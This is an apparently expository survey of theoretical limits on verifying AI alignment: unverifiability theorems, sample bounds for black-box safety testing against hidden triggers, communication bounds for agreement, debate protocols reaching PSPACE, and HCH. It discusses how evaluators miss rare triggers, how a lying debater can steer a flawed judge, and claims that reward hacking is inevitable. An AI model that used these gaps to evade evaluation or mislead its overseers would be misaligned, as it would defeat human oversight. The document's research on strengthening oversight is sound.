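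Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, relies on computability rather than NP-hardness. His "Unverifiability Theorem" states that no universal procedure can certify highly expressive AI systems infallibly, completely and tractably. He assumes that a general AI is Turing-complete and can rewrite itself without limit. If its inputs are unbounded, the result follows from Rice's theorem. For finite hardware, he uses Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can list exactly the statements that hold in every finite structure. He concludes that no algorithm can certify all finite configurations at once. He accepts that the safety of one fixed finite system is decidable, though the computation may be intractable.

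That concession covers any model a company has built, at least until the model changes. For systems that rewrite themselves, Gumbau Mezquita proves that no algorithm can decide in every case whether safety will survive the next rewrite. Proofs about particular systems are still possible. If a fixed piece of code screens every action and the system can't alter or bypass that code, we can prove that the screened property survives any rewrite of the rest. He treats such shields as sacrificing generality, but we can't tell from the theorem how much generality a developer would have to give up.

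He also argues that a second AI can't supervise the first, since any supervisor able to audit a general AI must also be general and so equally unverifiable. This seems wrong if the supervisor can require proofs of safety. Checking a proof can take far less ability than finding it, just as it can be easier to check that an assignment satisfies a formula than to find one that does. A supervisor that rejects every system without a valid proof never has to decide whether an arbitrary program is safe, though it will also reject some safe ones. The article is a single-author preprint on Zenodo, a repository that does not require peer review.

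*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites several of these results, including Yao's, and draws a more cautious conclusion, which is about as strong as the theorems support. Großmann writes that these are worst-case results and don't make every restricted system or property hard to verify, but that they count against a general procedure for certifying alignment in open-ended use.

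### Building systems that are easier to verify

The bank's requirement that higher income should never lower a score is a case of *monotonicity*. Checking it for an arbitrary ReLU network is coNP-complete, according to Wurm. But if the bank trains a network whose weights are all zero or positive, raising an input can never lower the output of any node. The whole network is then monotone, and the bank can verify this by checking the signs of the weights. The restriction limits what the network can represent, so the bank would have to decide whether the guarantee is worth any loss of accuracy.

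*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) proposes a general version of this approach, which starts from components proved to have the desired property and combines them only through operations that preserve it. The paper's main example is halting. Each layer of a network takes a fixed amount of computation, so a network with finitely many layers always halts. Questions about such systems are decidable, but may still be intractable.

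Halting suits this method unusually well. Nobody has a comparable stock of components that never mislead a user, or rules for combining them that would preserve that property. According to the paper, the main practical difficulty is defining the judge, the function that decides whether an output is acceptable for a given input. The paper also notes that someone can get around a guarantee that covers only the model by translating a forbidden request into one the model accepts, then translating the answer back.

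A developer can also settle for a property that a short program can enforce. If every payment an agent proposes passes through ten lines of code that reject transfers above £1,000, those lines guarantee the limit however the agent behaves, provided it can't tamper with them. But the agent could still send ten payments of £900 to a fraudster, and a rule against paying fraudsters is much harder to write in ten lines.

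### How many tests it takes to see a rare failure

An evaluator without access to the weights can draw inputs at random, run the model and judge the results. Suppose the model fails on a fraction ε of inputs. One test misses the failure with probability 1 − ε, and m independent tests all miss it with probability (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). To bring this down to η, it is enough to have

$$m \ge \frac{\ln(1/\eta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

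To detect a failure rate of one in a million with 95% confidence, an evaluator needs about ln(1/0.05)/10⁻⁶, or 3 million, tests. A million tests would miss the failure 37% of the time, and ten thousand would miss it 99% of the time. If people used the model a billion times a day, it would fail about a thousand times daily.

The formula doesn't depend on the model's size. Random testing avoids the hardness of verification by estimating a failure rate instead of checking every input. A clean run of 3 million tests is good evidence against a failure rate above one in a million, but it offers little protection against an attacker who searches for the inputs that still cause failures. The calculation also assumes that the judge recognises every failure. A judge who notices only half of them sees an effective rate of ε/2 and needs 6 million tests for the same evidence.

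Another assumption is that test inputs resemble the inputs the model will meet in use. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, a single-author preprint, studies what happens when they don't. One of his examples is a self-driving car that developers rarely test in snow, and that a customer then drives in a snowy region. In his model, certain inputs trigger unsafe behaviour. They appear with probability at most ε in testing and at least δ in deployment, and L is the difference in average loss between trigger inputs and others, on a scale from 0 to 1. For an evaluator who draws m random tests, the expected error in estimating deployment risk is in the worst case at least

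$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m.$$

The proof compares a safe model with an unsafe one that behaves identically except on trigger inputs. Until a test includes a trigger, the evaluator sees the same outputs from both, so any estimate must be badly wrong for at least one of them. Suppose the trigger is snow, which appears in one test in a million but on a tenth of real journeys, and L is 1. The true risk is then 0% for the safe model and 10% for the unsafe one, and after 100,000 tests the estimate is still off by at least 2.3 percentage points on average.

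An evaluator might do better by choosing each input based on earlier outputs. To bound this advantage, Srivastava places the triggers at random, so each new input is a trigger with probability ε regardless of what the evaluator has already seen. Adaptive choices then don't help, and finding a one-in-a-million trigger with 95% probability still takes about 3 million queries. This is a pessimistic model of red-teaming, because real failures often cluster around a topic or a language, and a skilled tester can use those patterns to find them.

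The adaptive bound on the error in the risk estimate is much weaker than the one for random tests:

$$\frac{\varepsilon L}{4}(1-m\varepsilon).$$

With 100,000 queries and the same ε and L, it comes to about two in ten million. Triggers scattered at random are on average as rare in deployment as in testing, so an evaluator who misses them hasn't misjudged the risk by much. To get triggers that are common in deployment but that an adaptive evaluator can't find, Srivastava has to assume that certain cryptographic functions are hard to invert. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) also uses cryptographic assumptions to prove that for some language models no efficient external filter can reliably screen out harmful prompts, and that screening outputs can be intractable too.

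Srivastava contrasts these limits with an evaluator who can look inside the model using a probe, an imperfect detector for the hidden trigger. Let γ be the sum of the probe's accuracies on trigger and ordinary inputs, minus 1. To estimate deployment risk to within r, with probability of failure at most η, it is enough to take

$$m \ge \frac{18}{\gamma^2 r^2}\,\ln\frac{12}{\eta}$$

samples. A probe that is right 90% of the time on both kinds of input has γ = 0.8, so estimating the risk to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 62,000 samples. The rarity of triggers in testing no longer matters.

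The comparison is confounded, though, because Srivastava's white-box evaluator is also allowed to sample from deployment. An evaluator who could do the same but observed only outputs would have a 95% chance of seeing a trigger present in 10% of inputs within 30 samples. If they could also measure the loss on each sample, then by a standard inequality about 740 samples would be enough for the same 5-point accuracy. Most of the improvement seems to come from seeing realistic inputs rather than the model's internals. The probe would be more valuable where the harm is hard to recognise from outputs, or where nobody wants to wait for it to happen.

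### How much communication agreement takes

All of this assumes that the people and systems doing the evaluation agree on which outputs are bad. Nayebi studies how much communication it takes to reach such agreement in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (AAAI 2026). His framework has N agents, some human and some AI, and M objectives, such as helpfulness, honesty and privacy. Each objective assigns a score between 0 and 1 to each of D possible states. A state could be a prompt together with everything the model did in response.

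The agents start with different beliefs and different partial information about the true state. They exchange messages and update their beliefs by Bayes's rule. They agree when, for every objective and every pair of agents, the expected scores differ by at most ε, with probability above 1 − δ. (These symbols have different meanings in Srivastava's bounds.) The agents report honestly, but the score they agree on need not be correct, and an AI system need not act on it. Nayebi studies this favourable case because, if agreement is hard to reach here, it should be at least as hard with noise, limited computation or dishonesty.

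He proves that in some cases every protocol needs at least on the order of

$$M N^2 \log(1/\varepsilon)$$

bits of communication, even if the agents have unlimited computing power. Roughly, log(1/ε) is the number of bits needed to state a score to within ε, and N² reflects the number of pairs of agents. If AI systems had to agree only with one human overseer and not with each other, the number of pairs would grow with N instead. In the other direction, he gives a protocol that always reaches agreement after at most on the order of

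$$M N^2 D + \frac{M^3 N^7}{\varepsilon^2\delta^2}$$

messages. Each message can be as simple as "high", "medium" or "low", which takes two bits.

For 5 objectives, 10 agents, a million states, and ε = δ = 0.1, the lower bound is about 1,700 bits and the upper bound is about 12.5 trillion messages, ignoring the constant factors that both bounds leave out. Nearly all of the upper bound comes from its second term. Nayebi describes his bounds as matching up to polynomial terms, but in this example those terms make a difference of more than ten billion. Doubling the number of objectives doubles the lower bound and multiplies the second term of the upper bound by 8. Doubling the number of agents multiplies the lower bound by 4 and that second term by 128.

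A lower bound of two hundred bytes is too small to be a barrier to alignment. Even with 1,000 objectives and 100 agents, the bound is only about 4 megabytes. It becomes prohibitive if the number of objectives is astronomical, for instance if each state needs a separate objective and a state takes 100 bits to describe. Nayebi's conclusion that encoding "all human values" is intractable therefore depends on those values being extremely numerous and hard to summarise. The bound is no obstacle if most of them follow from a manageable number of principles, and the theorem doesn't establish whether they do.

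The number of states matters more in a second lower bound, which applies to a narrower class of protocols. In these, the agents first work out a common starting belief using a particular set of equations, and each bit of a message can shift the relative likelihood of two states by at most a constant factor. If ν measures how far apart the agents' initial beliefs are, they need on the order of

$$M N^2\,\bigl(D\nu + \log(1/\varepsilon)\bigr)$$

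bits in the worst case. With ν = 0.1, the example above now needs about 50 million bits, or 6 megabytes, which is still affordable. But each extra bit in the description of a state doubles D. If a state takes 100 bits to describe, the bound exceeds 10³¹ bits.

Agents with limited computing power may need far more, since they have to estimate each other's beliefs by sampling. Nayebi calculates an upper bound for two agents who share a starting belief and have a single objective, with ε = δ = ½. The bound is about 10 to the power 10^13.3 sampling and evaluation steps, vastly more than the number of atoms in the universe. It applies to one protocol, which also requires the agents' messages to be statistically hard to distinguish from those of ideal reasoners. A bound this large makes the guarantee useless in practice, but it doesn't rule out a protocol that needs fewer steps.

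Nayebi does prove a lower bound for protocols that sample in this way. If two agents' beliefs differ by only ν, they may need about 1/ν samples to discover the difference, and in some cases ν is as small as e^(−D). Rare failures are similarly hard to find, since an event with probability one in a million takes about a million samples to find. Nayebi infers that reward hacking, where a system exploits flaws in its reward, is "globally inevitable". The theorem shows that sampling will miss some rare states, but whether a system finds and exploits them depends on how it searches and what the reward is there. A difference as small as e^(−D) also hardly changes an average of scores between 0 and 1, so it matters mainly when an objective singles out the rare state.

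The amount of communication required is manageable when there are few objectives, the states can be described coarsely and the agents start with similar beliefs. Nayebi recommends agreeing on a small set of values and concentrating oversight on the states where mistakes would be most serious. For the payment agent, evaluators might describe each transfer by ten yes-or-no facts, such as whether the recipient is new and whether the amount is unusual. That leaves 1,024 states, and with the other numbers unchanged, the second lower bound falls to about 53,000 bits, or under 7 kilobytes. This reduction is useful only if the ten facts capture whatever makes a payment harmful, which the evaluators have to judge for themselves.

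## Debate with unlimited debaters reaches PSPACE

A judge who can't tell whether an AI system's answer is right may still be able to follow an argument about it between two systems. In the game that Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two debaters, Alice and Bob, each answer the same question. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss. The full debate is necessary only during training, and a developer using the trained system can ask for an answer without running a debate.

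Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob until Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side no longer expects another statement to change the judge's mind. Each statement attacks the one before it, so nobody lists the beaches of Bali or describes the Alaskan summer. If Alice had replied to "Bali" with "Hawaii", she would have lost, since giving up Alaska concedes that Bob had the better answer. The full case for an answer may be an enormous tree of points and counterpoints, but the judge hears only the one path through it that two strong opponents choose.

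### Each statement adds a quantifier

If a polynomial-time algorithm H replaces the human judge, the length of the debate determines which questions it can settle. In a debate with one statement x from Alice and one reply y from Bob, Alice can win exactly when there is an x such that H accepts for all y. Deciding whether such an x exists is a problem in the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Irving and colleagues list the complexity class for each debate length and pair each class with a way of training AI systems.

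| Statements | The answer to q is yes when | Class | Training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | H(q) | P | supervised learning |
| 1 | ∃x H(q, x) | NP | reinforcement learning |
| 2 | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P | two-round games |
| n (fixed) | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ … H(q, x₀, …, xₙ₋₁) | ΣₙP | n-round games |
| polynomial in the length of q | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ … H(q, x₀, …) | PSPACE | games of variable length |

In supervised learning, a model imitates answers that the judge could have given alone. In reinforcement learning, it looks for an answer that the judge will accept, which is why the second row corresponds to NP. Every row assumes that training has found the best play. Even for the second row, this means solving NP-hard problems.

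### Why debate reaches PSPACE and no further

Irving and colleagues prove that debate reaches PSPACE by citing a textbook theorem that turns any PSPACE problem into a formula with alternating quantifiers. A more direct argument shows what the debaters would say. Take a program that solves the problem with s bits of memory, where those bits include everything that affects its next step. It has at most 2ˢ possible states, so if it accepts an input, it does so within 2ˢ steps. We can have it clear its memory and stay in the same state once it accepts, so that there is only one accepting state.

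Alice claims that after 2ˢ steps the program is in the accepting state. To defend this, she writes down its state halfway through. Bob picks the first or the second half, and Alice has to give the state at the midpoint of that half. After s rounds a single step is left, and the judge checks whether the program would take it.

If Alice's claim is true, she can name the real midpoint every time, and Bob never has a false half to choose. If it is false, at least one half is false whatever midpoint she names, because two true halves would make the whole claim true. Bob picks a false half each time, and the debate ends at a step that the program would not take. A program with 100 bits of memory can run for about 10³⁰ steps, but the debate about it takes only 100 rounds. In each round, Alice writes one 100-bit state and Bob writes one bit.

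Conversely, no polynomial-time judge can take this kind of debate beyond PSPACE. The search that decides formula games can also determine who wins a debate under optimal play. It stores only the current line of play and runs the judge H at the end of each line. Because H runs in polynomial time, it uses only a polynomial amount of memory, which the search then reuses. Twenty statements of 1,000 bits each allow more than 10⁶⁰²⁰ different debates, but storing one of them takes only 20,000 bits. A computer with polynomial memory and enough time could therefore answer, without debaters, any question that optimal debate answers correctly.

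The proof requires both debaters to see everything that has been said. *Writeup*, a 2020 forum post by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, introduced cross-examination, which can raise the limit to NEXP if the judge may question a copy of a debater that has not seen the later debate.

A single prover can also reach PSPACE if the judge asks random questions, so adding an opponent doesn't enlarge the class. The opponent helps because the theorem then relativises, meaning that both halves of the proof still work if some of the program's steps are polynomial-length queries to a human-judgment oracle. The judge then needs at most one human judgment, for the last step.

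### A false count of primes

Irving and colleagues illustrate the halving method with the number of primes in a range. There are 25 primes up to 100. Suppose Alice claims there are 26. She has to give a count for each half of the range, and the two counts must add up to 26, so at least one of them is wrong. Bob picks a wrong one, and Alice splits that half again.

| Range | Alice's count | True count | Alice's split | Bob picks |
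|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 26 | 25 | 15 + 11 | 51–100 |
| 51–100 | 11 | 10 | 6 + 5 | 76–100 |
| 76–100 | 5 | 4 | 3 + 2 | 76–88 |
| 76–88 | 3 | 2 | 1 + 2 | 83–88 |
| 83–88 | 2 | 1 | 1 + 1 | 86–88 |
| 86–88 | 1 | 0 | 1 + 0 | 86–87 |
| 86–87 | 1 | 0 | 0 + 1 | 87 |

The judge checks seven additions and then whether 87 is prime. It is 3 × 29, so Bob wins. Alice could have split her counts differently, but the debate would still have ended at a single number she was wrong about. If she says 25 and splits truthfully, Bob cannot win.

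For numbers of up to n bits, the debate takes n rounds and the judge's work stays small. But both debaters need to count primes to play well, and the fastest algorithm for this that Irving and colleagues cite takes about 2^(n/2) steps, or 10⁴⁵ at n = 300. Suppose Bob can't count and picks halves at random, while Alice keeps her error in one half at a time. He then follows the error to the end with probability 1/128 in the example above and 2⁻³⁰⁰ at n = 300.

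The same method can determine what a deterministic simulation will do after an exponential number of steps, but it fails when the steps involve chance, because Alice could pick the random outcomes that favor her.

### The MNIST experiment

Irving and colleagues also tested a small debate using MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Two debaters see an image that the judge can't see. Each claims that the image shows a certain digit, and they take turns revealing one pixel at a time, four or six in total. They can reveal only inked pixels and can't lie about them, but they can choose misleading ones. The judge is a neural network trained beforehand to recognise digits from a few random inked pixels. The winner is the debater whose digit the network rates as more likely.

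Irving and colleagues used untrained debaters, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. Both chose their pixels with a search program that tested 10,000 continuations per move on the judge itself. For each image, the researchers played games for all nine possible lies, averaged three runs of each, and scored the honest debater against the most successful lie. In a harder version, the liar didn't have to commit to a digit and won whenever the judge guessed wrong.

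| Pixels | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Debate, lie fixed in advance | Debate, lie not fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% | 59.7% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% | 74.4% |

The judge does much better than with random pixels, even though a liar who can consult the judge picks half of them. The experiment doesn't show how much of this gain comes from the contest between the debaters, because an honest debater picks the other half and a well-chosen pixel is more informative than a random one. Separating the two effects would have required a comparison with pixels picked by a single adviser of unknown honesty. The experiment also models superior ability as extra information. The debaters know something the judge doesn't, but they don't have to reason in ways the judge couldn't follow, and the revealed pixels are always genuine.

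With six pixels, some lie still succeeds on about one image in nine. The successful lies are concentrated on 8 and 9; a 5, for example, is easy to pass off as an 8. Irving and colleagues suspect that the rule about ink is responsible, because without it an honest debater could refute an 8 by revealing a blank pixel where an 8 would have ink.

### Revealing facts and making claims

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) studies a mathematical version of the pixel game. The debaters reveal true facts one at a time, and the judge updates its beliefs correctly except that it ignores why the debaters chose those facts. If each debater can reveal N facts, optimal play gives the right answer to every question that depends on at most N facts, but the answer can be as wrong as possible when a question depends on N + 1.

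For example, suppose a bridge is safe only if all 100 of its bolts are tight, and they are. If the judge thinks each bolt is as likely to be loose as tight, then even after an honest debater reveals 99 tight bolts, the judge gives the bridge only a 50% chance of being safe. The dishonest debater only has to talk about something else to keep the judge unconvinced. If the question is whether an odd number of switches are on, the judge learns nothing about the answer until the debaters reveal the last switch. A dishonest debater can also stall by raising unlikely problems that each take the honest debater a turn to dismiss.

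These failures are consistent with the PSPACE theorem, whose debaters can make claims about many facts at once. If the honest debater can claim that every bolt is tight, the opponent has to name a loose one, and the judge inspects that bolt. The debaters can settle whether an odd number of 1,000 switches are on by halving the disputed group over ten rounds, after which the judge looks at one switch. Kovařík and Carey themselves expect the success of debate to depend critically on such high-level claims and on holding debaters to them.

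Irving and colleagues tried this kind of debate informally with people, who argued about whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog. Each debater could reveal one pixel. Suppose the honest debater says a small rectangle is centred on the cat's green eye, and the liar says it is a blade of grass. The honest debater can reply that grass would also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. The liar then needs another explanation, and eventually the two disagree about the colour of a single pixel, which the honest debater reveals. Irving and colleagues found lying in this game extremely difficult, but report no formal results.

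Kovařík and Carey also suggest that a debate is probably a poor guide to the truth if swapping the order in which the debaters speak makes a large difference to who wins. In the six-pixel MNIST games, speaking second raised the honest debater's win rate from 87.4% to 90.4% when the lie was fixed in advance, and from 67.4% to 81.5% when it wasn't.

### Optimal play, refutation and the judge

Irving and colleagues base their proposal on the claim that in a debate it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie". In the theorem this is true by construction, because every false claim has a winning reply and the opponent always finds it. For real systems, where an opponent may lack the computing power to find the error, they call it an empirical question that needs a separate answer for each setting.

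No practical system will play optimally, so the behavior of near-optimal debaters matters. Irving and colleagues hope that such debaters would sometimes miss arguments but not try to mislead, though they admit that this is far from a solid argument. Training might also fail to converge. Both debaters could learn to be honest and then forget how to expose lies because they no longer encounter any, which would let the first one to start lying again win.

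The theorem also assumes that we can choose a suitable polynomial-time judge for each problem in PSPACE, and that this judge never makes a mistake. Human judges have habits and beliefs that nobody chose. In the prime-counting debate, Alice decides where to put the extra prime, and many people mistake 87 for a prime. If a judge is right about 99 of the numbers up to 100 but wrong about 87, Alice can steer every debate to 87 and win.

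People also tend to accept arguments for conclusions they already believe. Irving and colleagues list possible remedies, including panels of judges, better instructions and practice. They also suggest finding out which questions people judge badly and not relying on debate for those.

Some questions need a longer debate than the rules allow. Irving and colleagues want the judge to reward a debater who says so and can defend the claim. If the question is who wins a long board game and the limit is 100 moves, Alice can say that the game won't be over by then. They then play, with Alice trying to prolong the game and Bob trying to win within 100 moves. If Bob succeeds, he refutes her claim, and otherwise it stands. This works only if the judge doesn't accept claims of ignorance too easily, since otherwise debaters could plead ignorance on every question.

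### How much of the debate the judge has to read

A debate can have polynomially many statements, which may be more than a person can keep in mind. Irving and colleagues say the theorem still holds for a judge who can only look at a few consecutive statements at a time, but they worry that people would judge less reliably that way. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) ask how little a judge can read and still get the right answer.

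In this model, the question is a function f that maps n input bits to 0 or 1. The judge and both debaters know f, and both debaters see the input. Alice argues that the answer is 0 and Bob argues that it is 1. They write bits in turn for a fixed number of rounds. The judge then reads bits of the input and the transcript one at a time, and can choose each bit based on what it has read so far. A protocol is valid if the debater who is right can always force the correct verdict. The *debate query complexity* of f, or DQC(f), is the smallest number of bits that the judge of a valid protocol has to read in the worst case. It doesn't count the length of the transcript or the debaters' computation.

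If a circuit of s gates computes f, and each gate combines two bits, then

$$\mathrm{DQC}(f) \le \log_2 s + 3.$$

In the protocol that proves this, Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob points to one gate. The judge reads Bob's choice, which takes log₂ s bits, then the value Alice gave for that gate and the gate's two inputs. Bob wins if the value doesn't follow from the inputs, or if he pointed to the final gate and Alice gave its value as 1. Otherwise Alice wins.

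If the answer is 0, Alice can write the true values, and Bob has nothing to point to. If the answer is 1 and she makes every gate agree with its inputs, then all the values are true, so the final one is 1 and Bob points to it. If she instead writes a value that doesn't follow from its inputs, Bob points to that.

The formula F from the first section has a circuit of seven such gates, not counting negations of inputs. When x, y and z are all 1, F is true. Suppose Alice argues that F is false by writing that the bracket (¬x ∨ ¬y ∨ z) is 0. Bob points to the gate that combines ¬x ∨ ¬y, which is 0, with z, which is 1. The judge sees that 0 ∨ 1 is 1, so Alice loses. The judge has read six bits, three to identify the gate and three to check it, although reading x, y and z would have taken only three.

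Debate saves the judge more reading on larger circuits. With 2²⁰ gates, or about a million, the judge reads 23 bits while Alice writes about a million. Making the circuit a thousand times larger adds ten bits to the judge's reading. Alice has to write out all her values before Bob chooses. If she could wait and give only the three values the judge asks for, she could make up three that are consistent with each other.

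Brown-Cohen and colleagues also describe a protocol in which the debaters trace a path from the final gate back to one input bit. Alice chooses which input to follow at each "and" gate, and Bob chooses at each "or" gate. The judge reads one bit per level of the circuit and then the input bit. For some shallow circuits, the judge reads slightly fewer bits this way, but for a circuit with a million gates and 1,000 levels, the judge would read 1,001 bits instead of 23.

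### Lower bounds and PSPACE/poly

If the answer depends on every input bit, the judge has to read more than log₂ n bits. The value of each bit can determine which bit the judge reads next, so a judge who reads ℓ bits has at most 2^ℓ − 1 positions it might read. If an input bit isn't among them, flipping it doesn't change the debaters' game, so the same side wins. All n input bits must therefore be among those positions, which means 2^ℓ − 1 ≥ n.

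For example, whether an odd number of a million switches are on depends on every switch, so a judge working alone has to look at all of them. A circuit of just under a million gates can compute the answer if each gate outputs whether its two inputs differ. With debaters, the judge therefore needs to read at most 23 bits, and every protocol requires at least 20. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a judge who uses random choices and accepts an error rate of up to a third still needs at least log₂ n − 3 bits, where n is the number of switches, or 17 bits in this example.

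Their main theorem identifies the problems for which a judge can manage with O(log n) bits, meaning at most a constant times log n:

$$\mathsf{PSPACE/poly} = \{f : \mathrm{DQC}(f) \le O(\log n)\}.$$

PSPACE/poly contains the problems that a computer can solve with polynomial memory and an *advice string*, a text of polynomial length that depends only on the length of the input. To show that a judge needs to read only logarithmically many bits to decide these problems, we start with an ordinary debate and its polynomial-time judge. A circuit with m gates, where m is polynomial in the input length, can compute this judge's decision. After the debate, Alice writes out the value of every gate and Bob points to one gate. The new judge checks only that gate, reading log₂ m + 3 bits.

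Conversely, a judge that reads c log₂ n bits has fewer than nᶜ places to look, so an advice string of polynomial size can list where the judge looks and when it accepts. Dropping the rounds in which the judge never reads a bit leaves a debate of polynomial length, and the tree search from the earlier proof can then find the winner.

The theorem needs advice because DQC doesn't measure how hard it is to work out the judge's rule. Suppose the answer is yes for every input of length n if the n-th computer program halts, and no otherwise. All inputs of the same length have the same answer, so the judge doesn't have to read anything, but no algorithm can compute the answer for all lengths.

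Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that million-bit inputs need only around 20 queries, whatever the complexity of the problem, but 20 is the lower bound. If the original judge needs a circuit of n³ gates, their method has the judge read 63 bits. This is still very few, but the constant hidden in O(log n) depends on the problem.

In *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions* (1995), Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues proved that a judge who tosses O(log n) coins and reads only a constant number of bits of the debate can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE. They don't count the bits of the question that the judge reads, so their result doesn't conflict with the lower bound on DQC.

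*Constant-Coin Complete-Information Debates for P with Arbitrarily Small Strong Error* (Gezer, 2026) limits the judge's memory and randomness instead. For every problem in P, it constructs a judge whose memory and number of coin tosses don't grow with the input. The debaters simulate a machine that reads the input through several heads, and one debater reports what each head reads. The judge secretly follows one head to check the reports, then repeats the whole simulation. With six heads and a permitted error of 1%, the construction takes at most 53 rounds and 159 coin tosses, regardless of input length. But the judge has to read the whole debate, so the construction saves no reading time.

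### Why better lower bounds would be a breakthrough

A counting argument shows that for most functions of n bits, debate saves the judge almost no reading. There are about 2^(2ⁿ) such functions and far too few judges who read much less than n bits. But proving that a particular function in NP needs even slightly more than log₂ n bits would be a major result about circuits. Suppose somebody proved that DQC(f) is at least log₂ n + 6. The protocol above shows that DQC(f) is at most log₂ s + 3, where s is the size of the smallest circuit for f. Putting the two together gives

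$$\log_2 s \ge \log_2 n + 3, \quad\text{so}\quad s \ge 8n.$$

The best lower bound that Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite for an explicit function in NP is about 5n gates. For an input of a million bits, a proof that the judge must read 26 bits instead of 20 would therefore improve on that bound. They suggest that researchers might use debates to find new circuit bounds. By the same argument, the lack of proven stronger lower bounds is only weak evidence that none hold.

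### From bits to human effort

A person could read 23 bits in a few seconds, but judging the debate could take far longer. The model assumes that everyone already knows a circuit that computes the right answer, and nobody has such a circuit for deciding which of two summaries is more useful. At some point a person has to make a judgment, which may take a long time even if it produces only one bit. Deciding whether a 300-page safety report is sound, for example, could take a month.

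*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) therefore count queries to a human-judgment oracle. This measure is closer to what developers care about, though it counts easy and hard questions equally.

Mistakes also matter more when the judge reads so little. If a judge independently misreads each of 23 bits with probability 1%, the chance of at least one mistake is about 21%. Twenty of those bits identify the gate Bob chose. If one of them is wrong, the judge checks a different gate, probably finds nothing wrong, and decides for Alice even though she lied. Software could look up the gate reliably, but it couldn't replace the judge if the disputed step depends on human judgment.

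The bound also covers only one debate, while training may require millions. Irving and colleagues suggest training a model to predict the human verdicts, so that people judge only some of the debates. The total human effort then depends on how many verdicts the model needs for training, and the number of bits read per debate doesn't determine that.

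## Recursive oversight schemes and the classes they reach

In a debate, two opponents help the judge. In other proposals, the human overseer gets help from copies of the human or from earlier versions of the model in training. In *iterated amplification*, a person answers questions with a model's help, a new model learns to imitate the assisted person, and the person then works with the new model. If the assisted person always does better than the model alone, each round produces a better model.

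Paul Christiano's *Humans consulting HCH* (2016) describes the ideal end point of this process. Suppose Hugh can consult a machine that answers any question exactly as he would if he had access to the same machine. Hugh is then consulting a copy of himself, who can consult further copies, and so on. HCH stands for "humans consulting HCH". To decide whether a 300-page safety report is sound, Hugh might give thirty copies ten pages each, and a copy who found a suspicious calculation could pass it to another. Each copy reads at most ten pages, but the whole tree can do far more work than one person could.

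In the forum post *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020), Evan Hubinger asks which problems such schemes could settle. The human is a polynomial-time algorithm H that can consult the model M, and each consultation counts as one step. For HCH, a model is optimal if it always gives the answer H would give with its help:

$$M(q) = H(q, M)\quad\text{for every question } q.$$

A scheme *accesses* a complexity class if, for every problem in the class, we can choose H so that every optimal model answers every instance correctly. H doesn't have to be able to check those answers.

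### The proof for HCH on a six-step machine

In *weak HCH*, the copies exchange only text short enough for H to read. We show that weak HCH accesses EXP by having the copies simulate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer. The machine has a tape divided into cells and a head that reads one cell, rewrites it and moves one cell left or right. The machine below has two states and starts in state A on a tape of zeros.

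| State | Reads | Writes | Moves | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | right | B |
| A | 1 | 1 | left | B |
| B | 0 | 1 | left | A |
| B | 1 | 1 | right | stop |

The machine stops after six steps. In the record of its run, a letter marks the head's position and state, and S means the machine has stopped.

| Time | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | A0 | 0 |
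| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | B0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | A1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | B0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | A0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | B1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | S1 | 1 |

In Hubinger's original proof, each question contains a whole row. Each copy of H carries out one step and asks the next copy how the run ends from the new row, until one sees that the machine has stopped and the copies pass the answer back up the chain. This works as long as H can read a row, so it covers machines with polynomial memory and shows that weak HCH accesses PSPACE. But a machine that runs for exponential time can fill exponentially many cells, which makes a row too long for H to read.

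A commenter on the post sketched a way around this problem. Hubinger was already preparing a similar proof, and he published the correction six days after the original. In the corrected proof, each question is about one cell at one time. To find out whether the machine has stopped, we ask what is in cell 3 at time 6.

1. The copy who gets this question asks three others what was in cells 2, 3 and 4 at time 5. No other cell matters, because the head moves only one cell per step.
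2. They answer B1, 1 and 1, so the head was in cell 2, in state B, reading a 1.
3. By the last line of the rules, the head moves right and the machine stops. Cell 3 therefore contains S1, and the answer is yes.
4. Each of the three copies found their answer in the same way, from three questions about time 4. This continues back to time 0, where a copy can read the answer off the starting tape.

The answers about time 0 are correct, and if all the answers about one time are correct, so are the answers about the next. Therefore, only a correct M can satisfy the equation for all these questions. The proof needs every question to depend on earlier times. If H answered a question by asking M the same question and repeating the reply, any reply would satisfy the equation.

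The tree for this example contains 1,093 copies but only 49 different questions. For a machine that runs for 2¹⁰⁰ steps, there are about 10⁶⁰ different questions. Each is still short, since it takes only about 200 bits to specify the cell and the time, and H has to apply just one rule. (We can have the machine return to its starting cell before it stops, so that the top copy knows which cell to ask about.)

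If every chain of questions eventually ends, weak HCH can't go beyond EXP. There are only exponentially many questions short enough for H to read, so a computer with exponential time could fill in a table of all the answers.

### Learning from ratings

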